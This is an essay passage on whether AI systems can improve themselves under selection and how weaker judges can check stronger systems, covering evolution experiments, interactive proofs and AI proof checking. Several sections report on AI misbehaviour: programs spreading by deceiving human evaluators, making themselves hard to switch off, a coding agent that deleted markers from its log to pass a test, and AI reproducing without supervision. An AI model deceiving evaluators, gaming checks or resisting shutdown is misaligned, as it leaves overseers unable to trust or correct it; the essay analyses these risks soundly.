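The main attraction of this view is that selection for fitness works without an examiner. The ancestors of human beings became more intelligent without an intelligence test or a judge cleverer than they were, because those who coped better with hunger, predators and each other left more descendants. The result, according to Mahoney's post *Is there a model for RSI?* (2008), is about 10⁷ bits of genetic information that produce a brain able to learn about 10⁹ bits of knowledge.

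Fitness also settles trade-offs without a value for k. If clinics copy the fast X-ray program more often than the accurate one, the fast one is fitter in that market. Fitness has no maximum, unlike a benchmark score that stops at 100%, because a system can in principle always leave more copies than its best rival.

### Absolute and relative fitness

Absolute fitness is the average number of copies that one copy leaves in a generation. Relative fitness is that number divided by a competitor's. Suppose 100 copies each of programs A and B compete for computing power, first when it is plentiful and then when it is scarce:

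| Computing power | Copies left by each A | Copies left by each B | A after five generations | B after five generations | A's share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plentiful | 3 | 2 | 24,300 | 3,200 | 88% |
| Scarce | 0.9 | 0.6 | 59 | 8 | 88% |

A's fitness relative to B is 1.5 in both cases, and its share of the population grows equally fast. But when computing power is scarce, the population as a whole is dying out.

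It is natural to expect selection to raise average fitness. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, starts from a classical result, a version of the geneticist R. A. Fisher's theorem, which says that this is so if all copies are exact:

change in average fitness = variance of fitness / average fitness

If half the population has a fitness of 3 and half has a fitness of 2, the average is 2.5 and the variance is 0.25, so the average rises by 0.1 in the next generation. A variance is never negative, so the average can't fall.

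The guarantee no longer holds once offspring differ from their parents, and an AI system might design a successor that has little in common with it. In Harris's model, each program designs successors with fixed probabilities, and people decide how much computing power each program's descendants get, which is the program's fitness. If every program designs a single successor slightly worse than itself, selection has no alternatives to act on, and fitness falls with each generation.

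A program's long-run success depends on how well its descendants do. Suppose one program leaves four copies and each of its descendants leaves one, while another program leaves two copies and each of its descendants leaves three. After five generations the first line has 4 members and the second has 2 × 3⁴ = 162. Harris calls the long-run average growth per generation the lineage exponent. Real organisms show a milder gap between short-term and long-term success. *An empirical long-term competition among natural yeast isolates* found that short-term fitness largely, but not entirely, predicted which strains did well in the end.

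Harris proves that average fitness approaches the highest reachable value under two conditions. Fitness must have an upper bound, and every program must have at least some fixed chance of producing a locked copy of itself, which then makes only exact copies. The locked copies preserve gains that later redesigns would lose. But they eventually make up almost the whole population, and they no longer redesign anything, so the proof is less encouraging for recursive self-improvement than it sounds. The proof also requires an upper bound, which using fitness as the measure was supposed to make unnecessary. If fitness is unbounded, a large share of the population can remain at very low fitness even while the average rises sharply.

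### Mahoney's objection to evolution

Mahoney gave two reasons for leaving evolution out of recursive self-improvement. In his June 2008 post, he excluded genetic algorithms, in which programs change at random and an outside rule "not of the agent's choosing" determines which survive. In a message that September, which Denis quoted in a reply, he added that evolution's "goal" of competitive fitness conflicts with the goals of creatures that "want to eat, have sex, and not die". He classed economies with evolution because they tend towards an efficient organisation that can support many people, while the people in them want money.

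A model by Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, contains a neat example of such a conflict. In each generation one of two actions, a or b, turns out to be right for everybody. Those who chose it leave m offspring, and the others leave none. If action a is right with probability p, and each member of a lineage chooses it with probability f, the lineage's expected growth rate is:

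log m + p log f + (1 − p) log(1 − f)

This is highest when f = p. Suppose p is 0.7. An individual has the best chance of having offspring if it always chooses a, but a lineage whose members all did so would die out the first time b was right. In the fittest lineage, 30% of members choose b, even though it will probably leave them without offspring.

One reply to Mahoney is that an improver can use selection as a tool. Lo and Zhao compare three ways of adapting after the environment changes. In Darwinian evolution, behaviour is inherited and fixed, so a population may take arbitrarily long to adapt if individuals that already behave in the best way are rare. In Lamarckian evolution, individuals also learn, and pass on what they learn. In agent-directed evolution, an individual makes several variants of itself, evaluates them, keeps the best and decides how many to try. When learning works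 well enough, Lamarckian evolution is faster than Darwinian, and agent-directed evolution is faster than both.

This answers the complaint that selection comes from outside, since the agent now knows the criterion and applies it. But it also changes the measure of improvement. A system that chooses among its variants by its own criterion is improving at a goal, regardless of how many copies it leaves. The same is true of the Darwin Gödel Machine's archive, where the criterion is a benchmark score. Mahoney's exclusion is therefore sound for selection for fitness itself, but too broad if it covers every use of selection.

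An improver that sets its own criterion can also get it wrong. In Lo and Zhao's model, the growth a lineage loses by choosing a with probability f instead of p is:

p log(p/f) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − f))

With p at 0.7, a lineage that chooses a half the time loses about 0.08 per generation, so each generation is about 8% smaller than it could have been. Suppose its evaluator wrongly rewards choosing a 90% of the time. Once the lineage has fully adapted to this evaluator, it loses about 0.15, nearly twice as much as before it adapted, although its measured performance has risen. Lo and Zhao prove that trying more variants only brings it to the wrong target sooner. Natural selection can eventually correct the error because it acts on the offspring that individuals actually have, but this may be slow.

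### Gains that do not add up

Contest results can form a cycle, unlike scores on a single test, where C must score higher than A if C scores higher than B and B scores higher than A. Suppose B beats A 60% of the time, C beats B 60% of the time, and A beats C 60% of the time. If a laboratory replaces A with B, B with C, and C with A, each replacement counts as an improvement, but the laboratory ends up with the program it started with. A league table would not rank one program above another either, since each wins half its games overall.

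Buskirk, Rokes and Lang (2020), in *Adaptive evolution of nontransitive fitness in yeast*, documented something close to this in a single line of descent. They had grown about 600 populations of yeast for 1,000 generations, and noticed that a cell line from the end of one population's run lost in direct competition with the ancestor. So they competed three clones from that population in pairs: an early one from the start, an intermediate one from generation 335 and a late one from generation 1,000. The intermediate clone was 3.8% fitter than the early one, and the late clone was 1.2% fitter than the intermediate one. But the late clone often lost to the early one, although it would have been about 5% fitter if the gains had added up.

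The reason was a virus that lives inside the yeast and gives its host both a toxin that kills other yeast and immunity to that toxin. The early clone had both. The intermediate clone had lost the toxin but kept the immunity, and the late clone had lost both. The intermediate clone made no toxin, so the late clone's lack of immunity was a disadvantage only against the early clone. When Buskirk and colleagues removed the virus from the early clone, the late clone beat it by 4.3%.

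The late clone could beat even the toxic ancestor if it started out common enough, so which of the two is fitter depends on their starting proportions. The conditions for such reversals may not be rare. Of 142 populations with the same ancestor, about half had lost or weakened their killing ability by generation 1,000, and about a tenth had lost their immunity too. In their commentary *Failure to progress*, Greig and Ono (2021) take the result as confirmation that natural selection can reduce fitness.

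A developer who tests each version of an AI system only against the previous one could miss this kind of loss. The remedy is to keep the older versions and have new versions compete against them too.

### Bacteria and their frozen ancestor

The microbiologist Richard Lenski built his long-term experiment around that remedy. *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments* describes how it began in 1988 with 12 populations of the bacterium *E. coli*, all descended from one strain. Every day a researcher moves 1% of each population into fresh medium, where it grows a hundredfold over about 6.6 generations. The medium's composition never changes, and its limited glucose supply restricts growth. Every 500 generations the laboratory freezes a sample, which remains alive and can compete later.

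To measure fitness, researchers mix evolved bacteria with a reference strain, let both grow in the same medium, and divide the evolved bacteria's growth rate by the reference strain's. If the evolved bacteria double seven times while the reference strain doubles five times, their relative fitness is 1.4.

Measured against the frozen ancestor, average fitness rose quickly at first and then more slowly. An earlier study had fitted two curves to the first 50,000 generations. One levels off at a fitness of about 1.70. The other is a power law, which slows down but has no limit:

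fitness = (0.00515 × generations + 1)^0.095

In *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories*, Lenski, Wiser and colleagues (2015) tested both predictions with more than 1,100 new competitions. They used nine of the populations and, for precision, a reference strain from generation 40,000. All nine were fitter at generation 60,000 than at 40,000. The average gain was 5.1%, whereas the power law had predicted 3.9% and the curve with a limit 1.3%. They also compared results against the newer reference strain with results against the ancestor, and found no sign of the reversals seen in yeast.

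This is good evidence that fitness can keep rising for a very long time, even in a flask where nothing else changes, but it doesn't show that the rise accelerates. If the power law holds, the bacteria will not be twice as fit as their ancestor until about generation 286,000, after more than a century of daily transfers. Beneficial mutations tend to help less in bacteria that are already fitter.

Two details bear more directly on self-improvement. First, several populations evolved much higher mutation rates, and their fitness then rose faster. Blind selection had changed the process that produces improvements, which most self-editing coding agents have not been shown to do. Second, one of the populations that Lenski and colleagues had to leave out had evolved the ability to feed on citrate, a chemical in the medium that neither the ancestor nor any of the other populations can use. This was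 the most obviously new ability in the experiment, but it made the standard fitness test unusable for that population.

The experiment also qualifies the claim that fitness needs no examiner. Selection in the flask happens without one, but to find out whether today's bacteria are fitter than those of 1988, researchers had to preserve the ancestor, keep the growth medium the same and compete the two against each other.

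### Programs that fight for memory

Programs can evolve in the same way. In Tierra, an early artificial world, self-copying programs shared one memory and competed for processor time. Nobody set them a task, yet parasites appeared. A parasite depends on its host for part of its reproduction, so it may spread quickly but cannot live alone.

In Core War, a game from 1984, programs called warriors run in a shared memory, typically of 8,000 cells, and each tries to crash the others and be the last one running. Warriors can overwrite their own code and one another's. In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) had a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, write and revise warriors. In each round, their system evolved a new champion to beat the earlier ones.

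A warrior's fitness depends on how long it survives and how few others survive with it. In a battle between two, the programs share 2 points spread evenly over the running time, so one that crashes halfway through gets 0.5 and the survivor gets 1.5. The score measures a warrior only relative to its opponents. The project is named after the Red Queen in *Through the Looking-Glass*, who has to run to stay in the same place. Evolutionary biologists use her to illustrate the idea that species must keep adapting just to maintain their relative fitness, because their rivals are adapting too. Relative fitness can therefore stay level for many generations while ability rises.

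Kumar and colleagues needed opponents from outside the contest to see whether ability had risen. They first evolved a separate warrior against each of 294 warriors written by people. Of these human-written warriors, 96.3% lost to or drew with at least one evolved warrior, but each evolved warrior beat or drew with only 27.9% of them on average. Each had mostly specialized in beating one opponent. When champions instead evolved over many rounds against their predecessors, they did steadily better against 317 human-written warriors, and one of the best beat 80% of them.

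The system also produced cycles, in which one champion beat a second, the second beat a third and the third beat the first. Such cycles were 77% less common when each new warrior faced champions from up to ten earlier rounds instead of only the latest. So fitness can drive general improvement, but how much depends on the opponents, and in these experiments researchers chose which old champions to keep as opponents.

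### When less ability is fitter

An ability increases fitness only if it leads to more copies than it prevents. Some of the yeast populations contained viruses that had lost most of the toxin gene. Similar shortened viruses are known to outcompete complete ones inside a cell, presumably because there is less of them to copy.

The same thing can happen to language models. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, set up markets of 20 agents that all ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their written instructions. In each of 25 rounds, every agent did the same long calculation with five-digit numbers, and any answer earned 100 units of money. Agents that ran out of money were removed. To create each replacement, a language model rewrote the instructions of one of the five most profitable survivors. No agent knew the payment rule or got any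 feedback.

In one market a wrong answer cost 500 units, so an agent had to be right at least 80% of the time to break even. Average accuracy rose from 37% to 94%. In the other market wrong answers cost nothing, but each token of output cost one unit. An agent that used the initial average of 309 tokens would go bankrupt in its fifth round. Average use fell to 160 tokens, and accuracy fell from 37% to 10% because agents that wrote out less of their working got more sums wrong.

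Pilgrim and colleagues also ran a version that removed and copied agents at random. Accuracy in that version rose to 67%, although ten runs were too few to rule out chance. Since accuracy did not collapse there, the collapse was caused by selection rather than careless rewriting. Under selection, the agents in the final round were fitter than those in the first but much worse at arithmetic. The market charged for tokens and did not reward bad arithmetic directly, but accuracy fell along with token use because the two are linked.

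### Selection among AI systems

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that selection of this kind will shape AI as a whole. He relies on the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. AI systems meet all three because there are many of them, developers build new ones from old ones, and customers and rival companies copy some far more than others. Hendrycks defines an AI system's fitness as how much it propagates.

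Hendrycks worries about which traits will spread. An agent told never to break the law has fewer options than one told not to get caught, so in a competitive market the second may do better and spread. A system may also spread because it appears useful when it isn't, or because it has made itself hard to switch off. Hendrycks expects the most influential systems to become selfish, meaning that they will spread their own information at others' expense, whether or not they intend to. A few careful developers could not prevent this, because systems with fewer ethical constraints would outcompete theirs. AI generations could also be so short that evolutionary changes that take millennia in biology might take months.

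The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI meets Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. Dogs meet them too, but many breeds are docile because people killed aggressive animals or kept them from breeding. People likewise decide which AI systems to train, copy and withdraw. AI development also differs from blind evolution because engineers make large, planned changes and borrow ideas across product lines. Boudry and Friederich expect that AI systems would also select with foresight if they came to direct their own improvement. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) goes further, arguing that people select AI for its usefulness to them, which makes it submissive and flattering rather than domineering.

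The comparison with dogs is a strong answer to the claim that selection must produce selfishness. It is weaker as a reassurance, as its proponents partly concede, because people also breed dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for lethality. Breeders can also select only for traits they can see. In the token market, people set the payment rule, and accuracy still collapsed. Real customers would soon notice an assistant that got nine sums in ten wrong, but they may not notice one that is slightly too agreeable or hides its mistakes well.

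Harris's model covers the case where human evaluators decide which programs get copied, and a program's fitness is its real capability plus whatever it gains by deceiving them. A program with 70 points of capability and 20 of deception then leaves more descendants than an honest one with 80 of capability. Selection favours both qualities, so the population may become more capable and more deceptive together. Boudry and Friederich object to a related argument by saying that an AI system would hide selfish motives from its breeders only if it were already selfish. That is a fair objection about motives, but deception can spread in Harris's model without them, as long as misleading answers earn programs more copies.

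Both sides agree that if people lost control of copying, AI systems would face selection much like that in the wild. Boudry and Friederich compare this to domestic animals going feral, and they accept that AI systems reproducing without supervision and competing for computing time and money would be gravely dangerous. Lo and Zhao's companion paper, *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026), suggests that even natural selection need not produce purely selfish AI. In its model, AI that helps people gives up some immediate reproduction but strengthens the humans who support it, and a mixture of helpful and self-directed behaviour can grow faster in the long run than either alone.

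Harris suggests that, while people still control copying, programs should reproduce according to their results on a well-defined computational task instead of human opinion. This would remove the reward for charming an evaluator. But a test would again decide which programs are copied, and a program could still get copied by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, as the coding agent did when it deleted the markers from its log.

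## Can a system test something more capable than itself?

Unless natural selection chooses, somebody or something has to compare each new system with the old one. In recursive self-improvement, the new system is supposed to be more capable, and it may eventually be more capable than anyone available to judge it. In June 2008, Mahoney asked the SL4 mailing list whether a system could do the judging itself, and he doubted that it could.

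### The parent as sole judge

He wanted a working model in the form of a simulated world where agents of less than human intelligence make themselves more intelligent, up to the limits of the computer they run on. Nobody may tell the agents how to improve or give them an intelligence test from outside. If nobody could build even that, he asked, why should anyone believe that people are about to do it for real?

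Mahoney gave some reasons for optimism. People improve themselves through school and practice, although he thought this arguably does not count. Computers were also on course to match the brain's computing power within a few decades, after which a hardware upgrade might be enough to make a machine more intelligent. But he also argued that an agent that could reliably produce or test a more intelligent agent "would already be that smart". If sound, this argument would settle the question on its own.

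He did not spell out the steps, but the argument needs something like these. To keep its better children, a parent has to tell them from the worse ones, so it gives them problems and marks their answers. To mark the answers, it has to identify the right ones. But a parent that can identify the right answer to every problem its best child can solve could have solved those problems itself, so the child is no more intelligent than the parent. The last step is doubtful because a parent may be able to recognise a right answer that it could not have found.

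Five days later Mahoney stated explicitly that the parent must have "sole authority to make fitness decisions for its children". He acknowledged that this might be impossible in practice, since an accident beyond the parent's control could kill a child, but he thought there should at least be a mathematical model.

Yampolskiy also treats testing intelligence above one's own level as an unsolved problem. He adds Rice's theorem as an obstacle. It implies that no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether that program's behaviour has a given property, such as being very intelligent. However, a parent does not need to judge every possible program. It can discard any child it cannot judge, and lose only some good ones. Yampolskiy accepts that the theorem does not apply to programs designed for a specific goal.

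### Armstrong's replies

Stuart Armstrong, another contributor to the list, offered what he admitted was a "crude simplistic model". Mahoney took it to describe agents that start with an artificial limitation and remove it. He objected that the agents must be able to tell whether their offspring are free of the limitation, and that they can never rise above the level they would have had without it. For example, if a programmer restricts a ten-digit calculator to two digits, a calculator that lifts the restriction only recovers an ability the programmer had already built.

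Armstrong claimed to have shown that simple agents can improve themselves without evolution, and that there are approximate ways to measure intelligence above the human level. He conceded that there was a "big hole" between these claims, because neither shows that a system at least as intelligent as a human could improve itself this way. He expected that only a successful attempt would settle the question.

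He also complained, fairly, that nobody had clearly defined what it means for agents to figure things out for themselves. A parent that tests its children at chess relies on rules that somebody else gave it. If those rules count as outside help, hardly any agent can meet the condition. If they are allowed, it is hard to see why a parent should not also start with the rules for checking a proof.

Contributors had also suggested tests such as winning an election or making a blockbuster film. Mahoney objected that the judges are large groups of people, which are more intelligent than any one person, so the tests don't show how humanity could recognise an intelligence greater than its own collective intelligence.

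### Duels

Mahoney then looked for tests that a parent could run alone, and considered problems that are hard to solve but easy to check. His examples included factoring the product of two 1,000-digit prime numbers, writing a shorter program that prints a particular copy of Wikipedia, proving theorems and winning at chess.

In the chess version, an agent makes a randomly modified copy of itself, the two play, and the loser dies. After many rounds the survivor should play very well. Mahoney saw two flaws. A randomly modified copy might break the agreement, for example by killing its opponent after losing its queen. And if the agents solved chess completely, they could improve no further.

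Neither flaw shows that a judge must be as clever as the players. A referee that knows only the legal moves could stop the cheating, and the limit set by perfect play is far away. Someone who knows only the rules of chess, which fit on a few pages, can recognise a checkmate they could never have planned.

To avoid the limit, Mahoney considered puzzles that can grow without end. In his last proposal, parent and child make up puzzles for each other, such as finding x when A + x = B, and again only the winner survives. The puzzles are easy to check and may or may not be hard to solve. The winner should on average be at least a little more intelligent than the loser, but Mahoney believed the scheme would fail because the average child is less intelligent than its parent and the contest is too poor a test to make up for that.

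The objection holds for a single contest but not for many. Suppose one child in 100 is better than its parent and wins 60% of contests, while the other 99 win 40%. If a child can replace its parent by winning one contest, only about 1.5% of replacements are improvements. If it must win at least 550 of 1,000 independent contests, nearly every better child passes and a worse one almost never does. Finding each improvement then takes about 100,000 contests, so the parent can make up for a weak test by using more computing time, without becoming more capable.

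### Finding an answer and checking it

Even small numbers show the difference between finding an answer and checking one. To factor 8,633, a parent system can divide it by each prime in turn until it reaches 89, the 24th prime. If a child system answers "89 × 97", the parent can check this with one multiplication.

The difference grows quickly with the size of the number. Multiplying two 1,000-digit primes by the school method takes about a million one-digit multiplications, which a computer finishes in a fraction of a second. Recovering the primes by trial division could mean trying more than 10⁹⁹⁰ candidates. Faster methods exist, but no published method would let an ordinary computer finish. A parent can therefore quickly confirm an answer it could not have found, so the last step of the argument fails for problems of this kind.

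The parent can also produce a better child without knowing how. If it modifies itself at random often enough, it may find a better factoring program, and it can use the test to recognize when it has.

Some answers are harder to check. A child asked whether any of the numbers −7, −3, −2, 5 and 8 add up to zero can point to −3, −2 and 5, and the parent only has to add them. But if the child says that no selection from a list of 40 numbers adds up to zero, the parent has no single sum to check, and there are about a trillion selections to rule out.

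### How a weak verifier can check a strong prover

Since the 1980s, computer scientists have known a way for a weak system to check a more powerful one. In an interactive proof, a weak verifier questions a powerful, untrusted prover and uses random choices to catch false claims.

Suppose the prover claims that two networks of dots and lines are different, meaning that no relabelling of the dots would turn one into the other. The verifier cannot tell by itself whether this is true. It secretly tosses a coin to pick one of the networks, scrambles the labels and asks the prover which network it picked. If the networks differ, a powerful prover can always answer correctly. If they are the same network under different labels, the scrambled copy is equally likely to have come from either, so the prover can only guess. Over 20 rounds, a prover with a false claim has less than one chance in a million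 of guessing correctly every time.

A verifier can also check a sum that it could never add up itself. In a small example, the formula is f(x, y) = 2xy + x + 3y, where x and y can each be 0 or 1. Its four values are 0, 1, 3 and 6, and the prover claims that they total 10. The verifier first asks for the sum over y alone, as a formula in x. An honest prover sends 4x + 3, which gives 3 at x = 0 and 7 at x = 1, for a total of 10. The verifier then picks a random value of x, say 5, and computes f(5, 0) + f(5, 1) = 5 + 18 = 23. The prover's formula also gives 23 at x = 5.

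A prover that claimed a total of 12 would have to send a different formula, such as 4x + 4. Two different straight lines meet at one point at most, so if the verifier picks x at random from a thousand possible values, the false formula passes the check at most one time in a thousand. With 40 variables the sum has about a trillion terms, but the verifier needs only one round for each variable and a single evaluation of f at the end. One can write the number of selections from a list that add up to zero as a sum of this kind, so the verifier can check a claim that there are none in the same way.

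In 1990 Adi Shamir proved that the method lets a fast verifier check any answer that a computer could work out with a moderate amount of memory, even if the computer would need an extremely long time. One example is which player would win the board game Hex on a large board if both played perfectly. Shamir's proof built on work by Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan.

These results show that a judge can be less capable than what it judges, even when the stronger party is trying to deceive it. They apply only to claims with an exact meaning, and only when the prover can do the work the proof requires. "This child is more intelligent than its parent" has an exact meaning only after somebody has chosen a measure of intelligence.

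### Choosing hard problems

Mahoney's more basic objection to puzzles is that there are "no provably hard problems". People call a problem hard because many have tried and failed to solve it, so solving it proves only that the solver is slightly more intelligent than they were. He concluded that choosing hard problems takes "as much intelligence as solving them".

The statement about provably hard problems is false if taken literally. In 1965 Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved that programs with sufficiently more time can solve problems that no program can solve with less, a result called the time hierarchy theorem. Their proof uses the problem of taking a program's text, working out what the program would answer within a generous time limit if given that text as input, and then giving the opposite answer. Running the program until the limit solves this problem. A program that solved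 it much faster would have to give the opposite of its own answer when given its own text, which is impossible. Chess extended to larger boards is a more familiar example of a provably hard problem, because the time needed for perfect play grows exponentially with the size of the board.

But the theorem concerns whole families of problems, and a parent has to set particular ones. For any single puzzle, there is a trivial program that prints the right answer. Mahoney gives the example of deciding whether any numbers in a list add up to zero, which seems hard in general. If the list is 1, 2, 3 and so on, the answer is obviously no, and adding −1 to the list makes it obviously yes.

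He was also right that beliefs about hardness often rest on failed attempts. For decades most computer scientists accepted the exponential time hypothesis, which holds that the time needed to solve certain logical puzzles must, in the worst case, grow exponentially with their size. In October 2026 OpenAI's AI disproved it. *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that this does not provide a practical shortcut for every difficult problem. But a parent that had used the hypothesis to choose its tests would have relied on a false belief.

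The parent may need less intelligence to set a test than the child needs to pass it. For example, the parent can make a factoring puzzle by multiplying two random primes. It doesn't need a proof that the puzzle is hard, because it can try the puzzle itself. If the parent factors 20 of 100 such numbers, given an hour for each, and the child factors 70, the child is better at factoring them, regardless of what anyone later proves about factoring. Each step also requires only that the child be "slightly more intelligent", in Mahoney's words, since the child can then set puzzles that it fails to solve itself. The parent cannot conclude that the child has improved at anything else, because the child may have found a trick that works only for factoring.

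### Complexity and self-play

The June 2008 list of objections also included the claim that no program can output another of greater algorithmic complexity, meaning one whose shortest description is longer. McCabe corrected this to say that the output's complexity can exceed the combined complexity of the program and its input by at most a small constant. A program that takes in data from the world can therefore gain as much complexity as the data contain, and McCabe added that the input to any real device is enormously complex.

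Even for a program with no input, this limit, like Mahoney's bound on improving sequences, matters only if a more capable program has to be more complex. *Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement* disputes an argument from social media that a program must contain more of the world's complexity to predict more of the world. It replies that a bad predictor can be complex precisely because of its mistakes, since a full description of the predictor has to include all of them. A reader gives the example of a program that predicts the path of a ball thrown on the Moon by storing a hundred measured positions and drawing straight lines between them. A shorter and more accurate program stores the ball's starting position and velocity and the strength of gravity, and calculates the curve.

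The social-media argument works if the parent is already the shortest program that reaches its level of accuracy. A program written by people is very unlikely to be the shortest. The limit also does not cover running time, so a parent may still write a successor that makes the same predictions a thousand times faster.

AlphaZero, a program DeepMind announced in 2017, gained chess ability by playing itself but gained hardly any complexity, apart from its random choices. It began with the rules of chess and played random moves. Its neural network suggested moves and estimated who was winning, and a search used these suggestions to look several moves ahead. DeepMind trained the network to imitate the moves the search preferred and to predict the results of the games. After some hours of training on thousands of specialised chips, AlphaZero was beating Stockfish, one of the best chess programs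 people had written.

Self-play also suggests how a system can judge work beyond its present level. A network plays better when it searches ahead than when it picks a move immediately, so the system can use its slower answers to correct its quick ones. Similarly, a parent system may be able to spend a hundred hours checking work that its child can do in one.

### AI proofs and a small checker

Mathematics provided a real case in 2026, when a simple program checked work that no person had managed to do. In 1991 the mathematician Christopher Sogge proposed the local smoothing conjecture, which holds that waves can focus very sharply only for a short time. Mathematicians proved the two-dimensional case in 2019, according to *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* (杨, 2026), a report for the Chinese news site DoNews. On 18 October 2026 OpenAI's models produced a proof for every dimension, built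 around a new auxiliary equation. The proof also settles two other well-known conjectures that follow from local smoothing.

The next day OpenAI had the proof in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Lean's kernel, a small program, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms and earlier steps by fixed rules. The kernel contains no knowledge of waves and could never have found the argument, but it applies the same check whether the author is a student or a machine far more capable than any mathematician. Proving theorems was on Mahoney's own list of tests, and in this case the checker was reliable despite being much less capable than the prover.

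Lean certifies the formal statement, but Popular AI points out that people still have to check what that statement means. For example, "every even prime above 2 is divisible by 7" is true but worthless, because there are no such primes. A mistaken definition can make an impressive theorem similarly empty, and a system rewarded for accepted proofs might learn to produce such theorems. Reading the definitions is usually far less work than reading the proof, but the reader has to know what the theorem was supposed to mean.

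People can also credit a checker with more than it has checked. In December 2026, OpenAI released work on the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which holds that any smooth space with the overall shape of a four-dimensional sphere also has the same smooth structure as the standard sphere. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026), the proof checker Lean accepted a proof that one counterexample exists, which is enough to refute the conjecture. The six accompanying papers also state that there are infinitely many counterexamples, but readers still have to rely on the papers for that claim.

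### Judging research without a checker

Much of the work of building a better AI system has no automatic checker like Lean. A laboratory must decide which ideas are worth months of effort before anyone knows how they will turn out. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether AI models can make such choices in AI safety research.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 research proposals in answer to 45 questions. Ten researchers scored them from 1 to 5, with four researchers on each question, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart with strong confidence, and capped how often any proposal could appear, which left 92 pairs. To estimate expert performance, they checked how often these preferences agreed with scores from researchers who had not taken part in the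 same discussion, and found 77% agreement. Models matched the preferences on between about 41% and 60% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Anthropic's Fable 5 did best, but with so few pairs, its 60% is only narrowly better than chance.

Some of the models' errors had nothing to do with science. Swapping the order of two proposals changed the probability a model gave to one of them by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how closely a proposal answered its question, despite instructions not to. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, the models did better on pairs written for the same question. Such errors may be fixable. Fable 5's score rose from 48% to 60% when it was allowed to reason for longer, although most of the other models didn't improve consistently with extra reasoning.

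Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although Baig and colleagues place them among the leading models on general tests of AI agents. With only 92 pairs, small differences between models mean little, but these results provide no evidence that models that are better at other work are also better at judging proposals.

Before discussion and filtering, the experts' preferences matched those of other researchers only 53% of the time. A commenter on *TASTE* calculated that the experts had spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and argued that neither they nor the models had enough time to form a considered opinion. Under this scoring, a model with better judgement than the experts would also lose marks wherever it was right and they were wrong. *TASTE* did not show whether its best model could judge the work of a more capable one, because an older model, Claude Opus 4.6,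 had written the proposals.

### The bootstrap fallacy

Science advances even though experts agree poorly about which research is promising. Hall (2007) makes this advance central to his answer in *Self-improving AI* to some AI researchers who call it a mistake, the "bootstrap fallacy", to think that a machine could learn and improve itself without limit.

Hall separates this question from whether a system can build its equal and whether it can work faster. People might build a machine as intelligent as themselves, and that machine might build another, without any of them surpassing that level. A machine that reads a book in a second may still have the same limits as a slow reader. Hall uses "universality" for the level of ability, if there is one, at which a system can improve itself indefinitely.

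Experience supported the sceptics. Chimpanzees learn a great deal but will never build an artificial chimpanzee mind. Douglas Lenat's AM, a program that looked for interesting mathematical ideas, and its successor Eurisko, which could also revise its own rules of thumb, began well but then stalled. There is also a theoretical argument for the sceptics' view. A learner needs built-in assumptions to learn quickly, but the stronger those assumptions are, the less it can learn outside the area they suit.

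Hall finds the example of the scientific community more convincing than any of this. One scientist has a limited memory and lifespan and may get stuck in a mistaken way of thinking. A community contains people with different assumptions, some of whom turn out to be right, and he sees no upper limit on what it can learn. A machine that matched a human researcher could run as a community of researchers. He concludes that unlimited self-improvement is possible, but only for a community of machines at the level of research scientists, so any takeoff would be slower than some people feared.

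"No upper limit" goes further than a few centuries of science can support. Some of Hall's evidence is also out of date. He described automatic programming as one of the least developed parts of AI and expected the first human-level systems to be secretaries and truck drivers, but by 2026 AI was writing much of the code at the companies that build it. The old pattern of progress stalling has continued, however, and the agents in METR's training test also levelled off.

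Hall's community is a counterexample to the broad claim that nothing can improve beyond the level of its judges. Students surpass their teachers, and an astronomer who could never have devised a new theory of gravity can still check whether a planet is where the theory predicts. But the planet's position is outside information, which Mahoney ruled out. Under his strict rule, a parent can test a child's chess or factoring, but it may be unable to find out which of two medicines works. A more intelligent judge with the same information might do no better, because the obstacle in such cases is a lack of evidence.

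AI laboratories can collect evidence, so their remaining difficulty is delay. Suppose it takes two years to learn whether a research direction is worthwhile, and a laboratory builds a new system every four months. A person or system must then choose a direction for six generations before learning whether the first choice was right. Until then, those choices depend on the kind of judgement that the models in TASTE did badly at. The delay also gives mistakes time to build up. Yampolskiy warns that errors that do not harm performance are very hard to detect and may accumulate over generations until the system misjudges its own successors.

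## What the Turing test can show about superhuman capability

Judges in a Turing test only have to tell whether answers came from a machine or a person, and they might be able to do this even when they cannot grade the answers. However, a machine that outperforms people at something gains nothing in the test by showing it.

### The imitation game

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) replaced the question "Can machines think?", which he thought was too vague, with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. In most modern versions, the judge talks to a person and a machine and has to pick the person.

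*Who are you?* (2026) points out that the familiar figures of five minutes and 70% come from a separate prediction, not from this criterion. Turing expected that by about 2000, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of being right after five minutes.

The Turing test uses typed messages to separate intellectual abilities from physical ones, and the judge can ask about almost any subject. Turing treated success as sufficient for his purpose but not necessary, because a machine might do "something which ought to be described as thinking but which is very different" from human thought, and so fail. He called this objection very strong, but said it need not trouble us if a machine can play the game well.

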